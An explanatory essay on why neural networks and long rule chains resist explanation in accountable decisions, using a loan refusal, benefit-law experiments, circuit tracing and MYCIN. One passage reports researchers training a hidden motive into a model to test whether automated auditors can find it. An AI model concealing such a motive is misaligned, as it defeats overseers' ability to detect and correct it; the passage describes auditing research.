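# Why neural networks and long rule chains are hard to explain, and what that means for accountable decisions

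## What does it take to explain a decision that a computer helped to make?

Banks, hospitals, benefit offices and courts use computer systems to help them make decisions about people. In this practice, called *decision support*, the system provides a score, recommendation or classification. The people who make the decision remain *accountable* for it, which means that others can ask for their reasons and test those reasons, and that they must correct the decision if the reasons fail. Accountability gets difficult when part of the reasoning happened inside a machine.

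Neural networks and long chains of if-then rules are both hard to explain, but for nearly opposite reasons. A neural network computes with numbers that don't correspond to anything people have words for, while a chain of rules uses plain words throughout but can still be too long for anyone to follow. Some people doubt that an institution needs to explain its model to be accountable for a decision, but their argument also depends on what an explanation would have to contain.

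### A loan refusal

Suppose a woman asks a bank for an unsecured loan of $15,000. She fills in a form, the bank pulls her credit file, and a program reduces the information to a few figures. She earns $40,000 a year, and payments on her existing debts take 60% of her income. She paid late twice in the past year, and her savings would cover one month's repayments on the new loan. A model uses some of these figures to produce an output of 0.23, an estimated 23% chance that she will default. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 15%. A loan officer sees the score and the word "decline", finds no reason to refer the file to someone more senior, and signs the refusal letter. A week later the applicant calls to ask why she was refused.

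The officer can tell the applicant that 0.23 is more than 0.15, but that doesn't help her. She may want to know where the 0.23 came from, or who chose 0.15 as the limit, and the model contains only the first answer. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses a loan application as one of its test cases. It treats the senior staff who set the lender's policy as the people who make the decision, and the employee who deals with the customer as the person who passes it on.

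Other lenders have left more of the decision to a person. *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, 1995) describes an adviser that General Electric's mortgage-insurance business used on about 800,000 applications in two years. GENIUS produced one of four recommendations (approve, minor review, in-depth review, decline) in a few seconds, while an underwriter's own analysis took 15 to 45 minutes. The underwriter still made the decision. GENIUS displayed the concerns behind an unfavourable opinion alongside the recommendation, such as too little cash to close the purchase, because an underwriter's job was to give an opinion together with its basis. The builders thought a score alone would be enough for credit offers sent in bulk mailings.

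### Two ways to reach an answer

A *neural network* is a model that passes numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, using weights that it gets from data. Suppose the bank's network is tiny and reads three inputs: income in units of $100,000 (0.4), the share of income that goes on debt (0.6), and late payments divided by four (0.5). Its middle layer has two units. Each multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

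Unit 1: max(0, −1.0 × 0.4 + 2.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3) = 0.75

Unit 2: max(0, 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0

The output layer takes one more weighted sum, 1.6 × 0.75 − 2.0 × 0 − 2.4 = −1.2, and a last step converts that to a number between 0 and 1: 1 / (1 + e^1.2) = 0.23. A training procedure, not a person, set the weights. It started from arbitrary values and adjusted them repeatedly until the outputs came close to what had happened with past loans. Networks in practical use work the same way, with thousands or millions of weights, or far more.

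A rule system starts from facts and if-then rules that somebody wrote down. It also has an inference engine, which LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes as the part that applies the rules to known facts to deduce new ones. Suppose the bank has three rules. If savings cover less than two months' repayments, assets are weak. If assets are weak and the applicant paid late at least twice in the past year, the risk is high. If the risk is high and the loan is unsecured, the loan is declined. The engine finds that one month is less than two and adds "assets are weak" to its facts. That fact helps trigger the second rule, whose conclusion helps trigger the third, and the loan is refused. A series in which one rule's conclusion is a condition of the next is a *rule chain*. GENIUS had a similar structure. Months of reserves fed an opinion on assets, which fed an opinion on the applicant's history,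 and so upward, though at each stage the system mostly added up numerical evidence instead of firing a rule. Fannie Mae, the big American mortgage funder, also mixed methods in the 1990s, when its *Desktop Underwriter* applied both rules of thumb and statistics.

### Who is asking

Seeing the network's eleven numbers would not help the applicant understand the decision. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), a person in her position is likely to ask whether the treatment is fair and what she could do differently next time. A *counterfactual explanation* answers the second question by stating what would have had to be different for the output to change. If her debts had taken 40% of her income, the score would have been 0.14 and the bank would have lent to her. An income of $60,000, with the share going to debt unchanged, would have brought the score to 0.13. Both answers are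 true, so somebody has to choose which to tell her. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the "principal reasons" required by US credit law involve the same kind of choice, since they name some features and withhold others. The bank may also prefer to say little because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, a lender may fear an applicant who understands the system well enough to game it.

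The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score in this case. The late payments may date from a month the applicant spent in hospital, which the form doesn't record. To allow for that, the officer needs to know that late payments affected the score, and roughly by how much. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar problem in court. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know that they need to.

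An auditor from the regulator wants to know whether the bank followed its own policy for the ten thousand applicants before this one, and whether people with the same finances got the same answer. A *local explanation*, an account of one output for one case, cannot settle either question. The auditor needs to know how the model behaves as a whole.

The developer, meanwhile, wants to find out whether the program works as designed. If it read an applicant's debts in dollars where the network expects a share of income, the developer could catch the error by looking at the raw inputs and intermediate numbers, which are useless to the applicant. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, finds the same difference in the expert systems of the 1970s, whose developers wanted to check the sequence of rules and whose users wanted assurance that they could trust the conclusion. The GENIUS team met a similar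 difference between underwriters, who needed reasons for the file in front of them, and risk managers, who needed to foresee how the system would behave before it went live.

Job titles are only a rough guide to any of this. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) warns against conflating a person's role, knowledge and needs. An applicant may know more than the officer, for example if the applicant is an accountant and the officer started the job three weeks ago.

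### What the answer could consist of

In one sense, the arithmetic above already explains the score. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that this holds however complex the network gets, because a conclusion that follows from a few premises still follows when somebody expands them into a great many. On their view, complexity makes the explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. That seems right, but the problem remains, because people at the bank can't draw a reason to offer from an explanation that none of them understands.

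One way to make decisions explainable is to use an *interpretable model*, which is small and simple enough that a person can see how it reaches each output. The bank's model could be a scorecard that adds up points for five facts and refuses applications below a certain total. Rudin doubts that a single definition of interpretability can serve every field. For data in neat columns, such as a loan application, the usual measure is how few elements the model has, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, gave interpretability as a reason for training its credit models by logistic regression, which turns one weighted sum into a probability.

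An *explanation layer* is a separate method that produces an account of a model's output afterwards, without changing the model. Most of the literature calls this post-hoc explanation. The bank might add a program that varies the applicant's figures, records how the score moves, and prints "debts too high". Besides counterfactuals, such a program might offer a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. Multiplying the applicant's inputs by the weights on their way through the network gives +1.92 for debt, +0.40 for late payments and −0.64 for income, before the constants and the final squeeze are applied. Or the program might offer a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts that fixes the output whatever the other facts are. Under the bank's three rules, one month of savings, two late payments and an unsecured loan guarantee a refusal whatever her salary.

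Any such account may be wrong about the model. It is *faithful* if it matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the account, and notes that an account can have either without the other. A letter that gave the applicant's short time in her job as the reason would sound sensible but be unfaithful, because that figure is not one of the network's inputs.

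Rule-based systems can produce a more direct record called a *trace*, which lists the rules or steps that led to a conclusion, in the order they ran. Users of MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could get one by asking HOW. The applicant's trace would show that savings under two months meant weak assets, weak assets and two late payments meant high risk, and high risk on an unsecured loan meant decline. It would not include the reason for the two-month threshold. The reason a rule or step is sound is its *justification*, which here might be that borrowers with less savings miss a payment at the first setback.

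The difference between a trace of a decision and a justification for it is easy to miss when the rule looks reasonable. So in 2017 the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing in Princeton CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, imagined a lender that considers people's sock colour because impeccable studies link it to default. The trace would be one line long and entirely clear, but most people would still feel that nobody had explained anything. Felten adds that lawyers tend to merge the two ideas, since a judge who is asked to explain a decision gives a justification.

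### Secrecy, size and missing meaning

People who call a model a black box may mean that its owner will not show it to them, that it is too large to understand as a whole, or that they can't make sense of its steps. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Suppose the bank uses the five-line points card but keeps it secret. The applicant learns nothing, even though the card is very simple. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats such secrecy as the simplest form of opacity because ordinary legal reform, such as a duty to disclose or to admit auditors, can remove it. Secrecy also has little to do with computers. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observe that an institution can just as easily hide the basis of a decision made without an algorithm. They add that publishing source code helps only people trained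 to read it, an old problem with expert matters of any kind.

Now suppose the bank publishes everything, which amounts to 4,000 rules, each a sentence in plain English. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that with enough rules, even simple ones, a person can't work out the decision by thought alone. Lipton calls the relevant test simulatability, which asks whether someone can take the input and the model and go through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test no type of model is interpretable by nature, and an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the test, and limits the depth of its decision trees, which are branching series of questions, so that they pass. Lipton also separates the size of a whole model from the length of one run through it. A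 tree with thousands of branches might need only ten questions to refuse our applicant, so the officer could follow her case easily without knowing what the tree would decide for the next applicant.

The number of rules is only one reason a model can be hard to explain. Selbst and Barocas also point to outputs that rise and then fall as an input grows, to sudden jumps, and to more variables than anyone can picture. GENIUS considered about a hundred attributes, and its builders estimated the possible combinations at around 10^24. Felten is fairly relaxed about complexity because one can always ask what-if questions, such as what another $1,000 of income would have done. He thinks complexity only prevents people from understanding the model as a whole. What-if answers give the applicant some help, but if the model contains jumps, the answer for $1,000 may not hold for $1,100. They also don't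 give auditors the overall understanding they need.

Missing meaning is a separate problem, and the tiny network shows it almost in isolation. All the weights are visible, and anyone can check the sum in a minute with a calculator. But it is unclear what unit 1's value of 0.75 represents. It is twice the debt share, minus income, plus half the late-payment figure, minus 0.3. Somebody at the bank might call it "financial strain", and the name might fit, but it would be a guess about a formula that training happened to produce. The network lacks what Lipton calls decomposability, where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. "Assets are weak" has an intuitive meaning, so the applicant can dispute it.

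Selbst and Barocas considered this a smaller worry in credit, where experts usually choose the inputs by hand, such as length of employment. That is fair for the inputs, but it does not cover the quantities that a network computes between input and output. Preece doubts that the weights of a multi-layer network would inform anyone, whether developer or user. A large network is therefore hard to explain both because of its size and because its internal quantities lack clear meaning, while a long rule chain can be hard to follow even though every step makes sense. Disclosure solves neither the problem of size nor that of missing meaning, and the rest of the discussion concerns these two difficulties in a bank that has already opened its files.

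## Why can a neural network's weights not be read as reasons?

In the bank's loan network, debt enters unit 1 with a weight of +2.0, and the applicant's debts did raise her score. Reading that weight as a reason works in her case because unit 2 happened to be at zero, so debt had only one route to the output. When an input has two open routes, its weights can mislead people about its effect, and a network with two inputs is enough to show this.

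### Two inputs and no fixed effect

Say the bank asks only whether an applicant moved home this year (a) and whether she changed job this year (b), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write relu(z) for the larger of z and 0, which is the same step the loan network uses. The new network is:

risk = relu(a + b) − 2 × relu(a + b − 1)

| Moved home (a) | Changed job (b) | relu(a + b) | relu(a + b − 1) | Risk |
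|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Either change signals risk only when it happens without the other. Someone at the bank might guess that people who move for a new job are settling down. The name "financial strain" for unit 1 of the loan network is also a guess.

Moving home adds 1 to the risk of an applicant who kept her job and subtracts 1 from the risk of an applicant who changed jobs, so no single number describes its effect for everyone. Multiplying the weights along each route from a to the output and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1. That would mean moving home always lowers the risk, which is wrong for every applicant who kept her job. Feature attributions, which also give each input a single number, have the same problem.

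A points card can't copy this network. It would have to give 0 points for no change and 1 point for either change alone, so it would give 2 points for both, when the right answer is 0. A formula needs an extra term for the combination, as in risk = a + b − 2ab. The last term is an *interaction*, a part of the output that depends on several inputs jointly.

Two inputs allow one interaction, but twenty yes/no inputs allow 1,048,555, one for each group of two or more inputs (2^20 possible groups, minus the empty group and the 20 single inputs). A network with twenty inputs and ten middle units has 221 weights and constants, which together determine the size of every interaction. Most of the interactions may be close to zero, but nobody can tell which by looking at the 221 numbers. A computer could quickly run all 1,048,576 possible applicants through the network, but the resulting table would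 be far too long to read, and each further input would double its length.

### Different weights, same answers

A network's weights can change size without changing its scores. Doubling the incoming weights and constant of unit 1 in the loan network makes them −2.0 for income, 4.0 for debt, 1.0 for late payments and −0.6 for the constant. The unit's value for the applicant then rises from 0.75 to 1.5. Halving its outgoing weight, from 1.6 to 0.8, keeps its contribution to the output at 1.2 and the score at 0.23. This works for every applicant because relu(2z) is twice relu(z). The same holds for any positive factor. So one can't tell whether a debt weight of 4.0 is stronger than one of 2.0 without knowing the unit's other weights.

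Some things do survive the change. Debt still counts twice as much as income inside unit 1, and in the opposite direction. But there is also a quite different way to get the answers in the table above:

risk = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Here the first unit comes on for people who moved but kept their job, and the second for people who changed jobs but didn't move. In the original version, one unit counted the changes and the other came on only when both had happened. An officer reading the original might say that the two changes cancel out, while an officer reading the new version might say that making only one of the changes is dangerous. Each would be describing her own network correctly, yet the two networks would give every applicant the same result. Training could produce either network, depending on its arbitrary starting values.

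### More concepts than units

Each unit in these toy networks has a meaning that can be stated in a phrase. This is harder in a *distributed representation*, where a concept corresponds to a pattern across several units and each unit takes part in several patterns. For example, a network with four units could represent six concepts by switching on two units for each. "Student" might be units 1 and 2, "seasonal worker" 1 and 3, "joint applicant" 1 and 4, "homeowner" 2 and 3, "recently divorced" 2 and 4, and "self-employed" 3 and 4. If unit 1 is on, an observer can conclude from it only that the applicant might be a student, a seasonal worker or a joint applicant.

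When a network represents more concepts than it has units, researchers call this *superposition*. A self-employed student switches on all four units, and so does a homeowner applying jointly, so these units can't distinguish the two applicants. The arrangement works only if few of the concepts come up at once, but a hundred units paired in this way could represent 4,950 concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give superposition as a likely part of the reason why units in language models typically do several unrelated jobs. A weight leading out of such a unit has to serve all of those jobs at once. A small credit network may have less superposition than a language model, but nobody can assume that each of its units stands for one thing.

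### A benefit with known rules

An institution might accept this if it could count on an accurate network to use the right grounds. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested whether accurate networks do so. He invented a welfare benefit that paid pensioners' costs for visiting a spouse in hospital, so that he would know the correct grounds for every decision. The claimant had to be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid four of the last five contributions, be the patient's spouse, not be absent from the UK, and have no more than £3,000 in capital. The sixth condition was that the hospital had to be near the claimant's home for an in-patient and far away for an out-patient.

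A program generated 2,400 training cases. Each had 64 inputs, of which 12 mattered and 52 were noise. In half the cases the claimant qualified, and the program built the other 1,200 to fail, 200 on each condition, with their remaining details filled in at random. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (layers between input and output). On 2,000 new cases, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, which he thought might be acceptable even for legal use.

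To test how the networks used age, he varied it from 0 to 100 for claimants who met the other five conditions. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, the output stayed close to "entitled" even at very low ages. The third network, the least accurate of the three, responded to age and sex, but its age thresholds were much too low and were 15 years apart for men and women instead of five. Distance did not affect the output of any of the networks.

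The networks could score so well because of how the failing cases were made. A claimant who was too young usually failed another condition too, since her other details were random. Bench-Capon calculated the accuracy of a network that applied four of the conditions and treated the other two as always met. It would reject the 800 cases built to fail one of the four. Each of the four conditions would also reject, by chance, about half of the remaining failing cases, reducing them from 400 to 200, then 100, 50 and finally 25. The network would therefore make 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 99%.

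He checked this with test cases in which every refused claimant failed on exactly one condition, and accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. If half of those cases qualified, as in the training data, his account predicts about 83% for networks that had learned four conditions perfectly. The networks had therefore probably not learned those four perfectly either. Rijsbosch, in *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, found the same when repeating the experiment with newer software and testing each condition separately. Overall accuracy was above 98%, but the networks had learned no condition perfectly. They reached around 86% on the simple yes/no conditions and 50% on distance, the same as random guessing.

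Bench-Capon reports that the raw weights gave no hint that sex mattered more than some of the noise inputs. He also trained a network in reverse, from the decision back to the inputs, to see which inputs stood out. Being a spouse, being absent, capital and contributions did, but two noise inputs ranked above sex, and neither distance nor in-patient status was in the top twelve. The table for moving home and changing job suggests why distance did not stand out. A short distance helps one kind of claimant and hurts the other, so distance has no overall effect for such a method to detect.

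Then he retrained the networks on refused cases that each failed only one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80% accuracy. The other two did as well as before on the original test and reached about 98% on the harder test. The grounds for their decisions also improved, though they now put the pension age at 45 for women and 50 for men.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, replicated all this with modern software, averaging over 50 runs, and added much larger training sets. Their approximate results for a network with one hidden layer were:

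| Training data | Original kind of test | Refusals fail one condition | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, refusals fail one or more conditions | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000 cases, refusals fail one or more conditions | 100% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| 2,400 cases, refusals fail one condition | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 cases, refusals fail one condition | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

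More data of the same kind helped only a little, while better-chosen data helped a lot. The networks were able to represent the difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues cut the problem down to age and distance alone, accuracy on both was 98% or higher. The networks had trouble with those conditions in the full problem because leaving them out added almost no error on the training data.

Results for an invented benefit with random claimants may reveal little about real benefits, but the second test by Steging and colleagues was closer to practice. It used the Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts, reduced to ten yes/no facts and 1,024 possible cases. They trained networks on 500 examples covering about a third of those cases, and accuracy was 98% to 99%. They then tested the networks on cases that met every condition for liability except that the act was not imputable to the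 person, meaning that the law did not hold the person responsible for it. The output should have been 0, but it averaged 0.875. Bench-Capon thought real benefit claims might train a network better than his first training set did, because people tend to claim when they nearly qualify. But he did not want to rely on that, and someone who doesn't already know the rules cannot check it.

Bench-Capon could build the right tests because he had written the conditions himself. A bank would find that harder, because nobody has a complete list of what makes people default, which is largely why lenders use networks. Rijsbosch cites similar results for other learning methods, so the failure isn't peculiar to networks. A small decision tree trained on the same claims might also leave out age, but anyone who read the tree would see that age was missing.

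### Tracing a large model's steps

Since 2025, researchers have got considerably better at finding meaning inside networks. Most of this work concerns large language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The best-known method is *circuit tracing*, developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers train a more readable replacement for part of the model. Lindsey and colleagues used a replacement with 30 million *features* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Few features are active at any moment, and many match something a person can name, such as a city or a symptom. For a given prompt, the researchers work out which features influenced which others in producing the next token. They drop the minor ones and group the rest by hand into a labelled diagram. To test the diagram, they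 suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

In the researchers' simplest example, Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

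Another case looks more like decision support. The model was told about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead. A doctor could argue with that explanation. But for a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the researchers could not tell from the diagram whether the model had compared the likely diagnoses at all.

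When Anthropic's researchers traced how a language model produced its answers, they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person could usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, but needed more time to check it. Anthropic estimated the effort at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. An auditor who spent one to two hours on each of ten thousand loan files would need 10,000 to 20,000 hours, and might get a usable picture of about 2,500 of them. This assumes loan files are as easy to trace as these short prompts, which seems unlikely.

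The replacement is also an imperfect copy. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, built its own replacement and reached 59% accuracy on individual tokens, which it describes as consistent with the original work. Lindsey and colleagues fill the gaps with correction terms that nobody can interpret, and they take as given the model's attention layers, which move information between words.

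The human labour needed to label these diagrams is falling quickly. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do the labelling, at about 5 cents for a small diagram and 60 cents for a large one. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step 97 times. *ADAG* (2026) automates the same job on a larger model. At 60 cents each, the auditor's ten thousand diagrams would cost $6,000. But questions about capitals are among the simplest examples of two-step reasoning, and on arithmetic Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to show the structure that researchers already knew was there.

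Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to describe a model's internal numbers in English instead of diagrams. One copy of the model turns a set of these numbers into a paragraph, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. The paragraph is separate from any reasoning a language model writes in its answer, whose faithfulness is a separate question. In one test, researchers trained a hidden motive into a model. Automated auditors found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

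The tool helps, but it still missed the motive in most attempts, and its paragraphs sometimes contain made-up content. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, show a paragraph containing quotations that don't appear in the original text. They tend to trust a paragraph's general theme more than its details. To check whether the themes affect the output, they took a paragraph about a planned rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and fed the difference back into the model. The rhyme changed about half the time. An officer who has to defend one refusal needs correct details, and the details are the least reliable part of these paragraphs.

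People also tend to ask for reasons when they think a decision is wrong, and explanations of this kind do worst on mistakes. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind some behaviour. They test it by running that part normally while overwriting the rest, for example with average values. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of the 59 circuits found by one method scored below 0.3 even on the kind of data they came from, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

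Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits that pass the usual tests also reproduce a model's errors. Their main example was GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to". The circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuits usually gave the right answer where the model had given the wrong one. The gap was smaller on some other tasks, partly because errors tend to be close calls that any small change could reverse. In the two-name task, the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared only equally close cases.

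The best-known circuit for this task, which researchers had worked out by hand, consists of 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Adding 63 more pieces, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on the correct answers. Accounting for most of the mistakes therefore took a much longer explanation than accounting for the correct answers.

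## Why does a long chain of correct rules fail to explain its conclusion?

The conditions in a rule have a plain meaning, unlike the units of a neural network. The builders of early rule systems expected students and users to understand the rules because human experts had supplied them. They were partly wrong. Even chains of only three rules can be hard to understand, and longer chains are harder.

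### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University to advise doctors on serious infections, worked backwards from its goals. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collected the rules with conclusions about the organism and checked their conditions. If it had not yet determined whether a condition held, doing so became a new goal, and the program either tried more rules or prompted the doctor for an answer.

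*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record MYCIN kept as it worked, a tree of goals showing which rules had succeeded or failed for each goal. A doctor could type WHY to move up the tree from the current question to the goal behind it, or HOW to move down to the rules or answers that had established a fact. The program could print any rule in English because its builders had assembled every rule from about 60 standard parts and written a template for each part.

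Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, describes a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN's 23rd question was whether Smith was a compromised host, a person with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN printed rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids.

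The doctor asked WHY a third time and got rule 543. If the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, the rule gives some evidence for E. coli (with a weight of 0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) or Pseudomonas. The doctor then answered no to the original question. Rule 343 established that Smith was not immunosuppressed and rule 395 that Smith had not received steroids, so rule 543 failed on its fourth condition.

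Every step here is accurate, and the replies answer one kind of "why". MYCIN handled the command by finding the rule that contained the current goal and what that rule drew a conclusion about, so the doctor learned what the program would use the answer for. Randall Davis, who built this facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer "why" in any other sense.

A doctor might reasonably have wanted to know why taking steroids was evidence of E. coli. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body. None of the three rules contains that explanation. Typing WHY a fourth time would not have produced it either, because the command only moved from one rule to another, in this case further up the tree towards the choice of treatment.

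### What the rules left out

Clancey found these gaps while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He had assumed that MYCIN's explanations would provide most of the teaching, and was surprised by how little they could help a student. He concluded that the rules lacked three kinds of knowledge, which he called support (the justification of a rule), structure and strategy.

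His best-known example of missing justification is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the child's teeth, which people consider undesirable. The rule links the child's age directly to the ban and leaves out the effect on teeth.

A doctor could follow the rule for years without harm, but would have no basis for making an exception without knowing the reason behind it. If a child has an infection that might be fatal, a doctor who knows that the drug discolours teeth can decide that this is the lesser evil and prescribe the drug. Clancey also describes a fungal meningitis from California's San Joaquin Valley that turned up in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally had to visit the valley to catch it, but freak winds had carried the organisms to them. A person who understood how the disease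 spread could make sense of these cases, but a program with MYCIN's rules could not.

Clancey found that writing down the reasons behind the rules was harder than it sounds. When he and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reciting steps they had in mind. Justifications also have no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to how the drug binds to bone, and soon after that to the theory of chemical bonds. How much justification is enough depends on what the listener knows. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, because they already know that nobody wants black teeth.

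The weights were also hard to interpret. Clancey reports that the weight on a causal rule generally combined two judgements, how likely the cause was and how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for E. coli might therefore partly reflect the danger of leaving it untreated. A doctor who disagreed with the weight couldn't tell which judgement to dispute.

Clancey used "structure" to mean the way concepts fit together. MYCIN did not contain the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. It had a rule connecting a low white blood cell count with E. coli, Pseudomonas and Klebsiella, the same three organisms as in the steroid rule. A doctor would see both rules as cases of one idea, that a patient with weakened defences is prone to infection by organisms already in the body. MYCIN stored them as separate entries that shared only their conclusions. Someone reading the rules would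 have to learn them one at a time, or already know the idea that connected them.

The conditions within a rule also served different purposes, but nothing in the rule marked which was which. Rule 535 has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. It concludes that there is evidence for pneumococcus or E. coli. Alcoholism is the only medical evidence in the rule. The first three conditions set the context, and the age condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, though a reader could easily mistake it for a risk factor. Clancey found that in the vast majority of MYCIN's rules, only one condition was left once he had removed those that set the context or screened out pointless questions. A trace that prints every condition in the same way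 doesn't show the reader which one that is.

Strategy is the plan behind the order of questions. In one consultation MYCIN asked about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, hospital-acquired infection, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. A student would find no strategy in the order of the rules for each goal, because MYCIN tried them in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had entered them. MYCIN may therefore have asked about crowding before alcoholism only because someone had entered one rule before the other.

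The program followed a higher-level method. It established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. But its authors had built this method into the order of conditions inside the rules, where it looked like everything else. Clancey had to draw the tree of goals to recover it. When he and a colleague rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for.

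MYCIN still gave good advice, and its trace was still useful to infectious-disease specialists, who could supply the missing medical knowledge from memory and might object to a rule as soon as they read it. But a patient, an auditor or a new member of staff who has to change a rule can't do that.

### What length adds

Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each condition is the conclusion of another rule with three conditions of its own. The number of rules triples at each level down. With five levels there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 rule applications, and the 81 rules at the bottom rest on 243 facts. The table also shows how often a reader would check the whole chain without a mistake, assuming 98% accuracy on each rule application and independent errors.

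| Levels | Rule applications | Facts at the bottom | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 98% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 92% |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 77% |
| 4 | 40 | 81 | 45% |
| 5 | 121 | 243 | 9% |
| 6 | 364 | 729 | 0.06% |

The last column is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of rule applications. A reader with 98% accuracy on each step would get all of 50 steps right 36% of the time, and all of 200 steps right less than 2% of the time. To have an even chance of getting all of 121 steps right, the reader would need 99.4% accuracy on each step.

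Real chains are less regular. Some branches end early, and the same fact may be used in several places, so a reader may have far fewer than 243 different facts to look up. Errors also aren't independent. Someone who misunderstands "compromised host" will go wrong wherever the term appears, so the mistakes will cluster in fewer readings. Some mistakes don't affect the conclusion.

A second reader makes checking much more reliable. If two people check 200 steps separately, make independent errors and settle every disagreement correctly, a mistake remains only where both get the same step wrong, and they get the whole chain right 92% of the time. An institution with enough staff could therefore check a long chain reliably, but it would have to pay for two full readings of every disputed case. The two readers' errors also might not be independent, because people with the same training may well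 share the same misunderstanding.

The facts need checking too. If the person filling in the form gets each of 243 facts right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, about 22% of forms will contain at least one mistake. In a chain where every condition has to hold, one mistake is enough to change the result. A trace will show the wrong fact, but only as one of 243 entries that look equally reliable.

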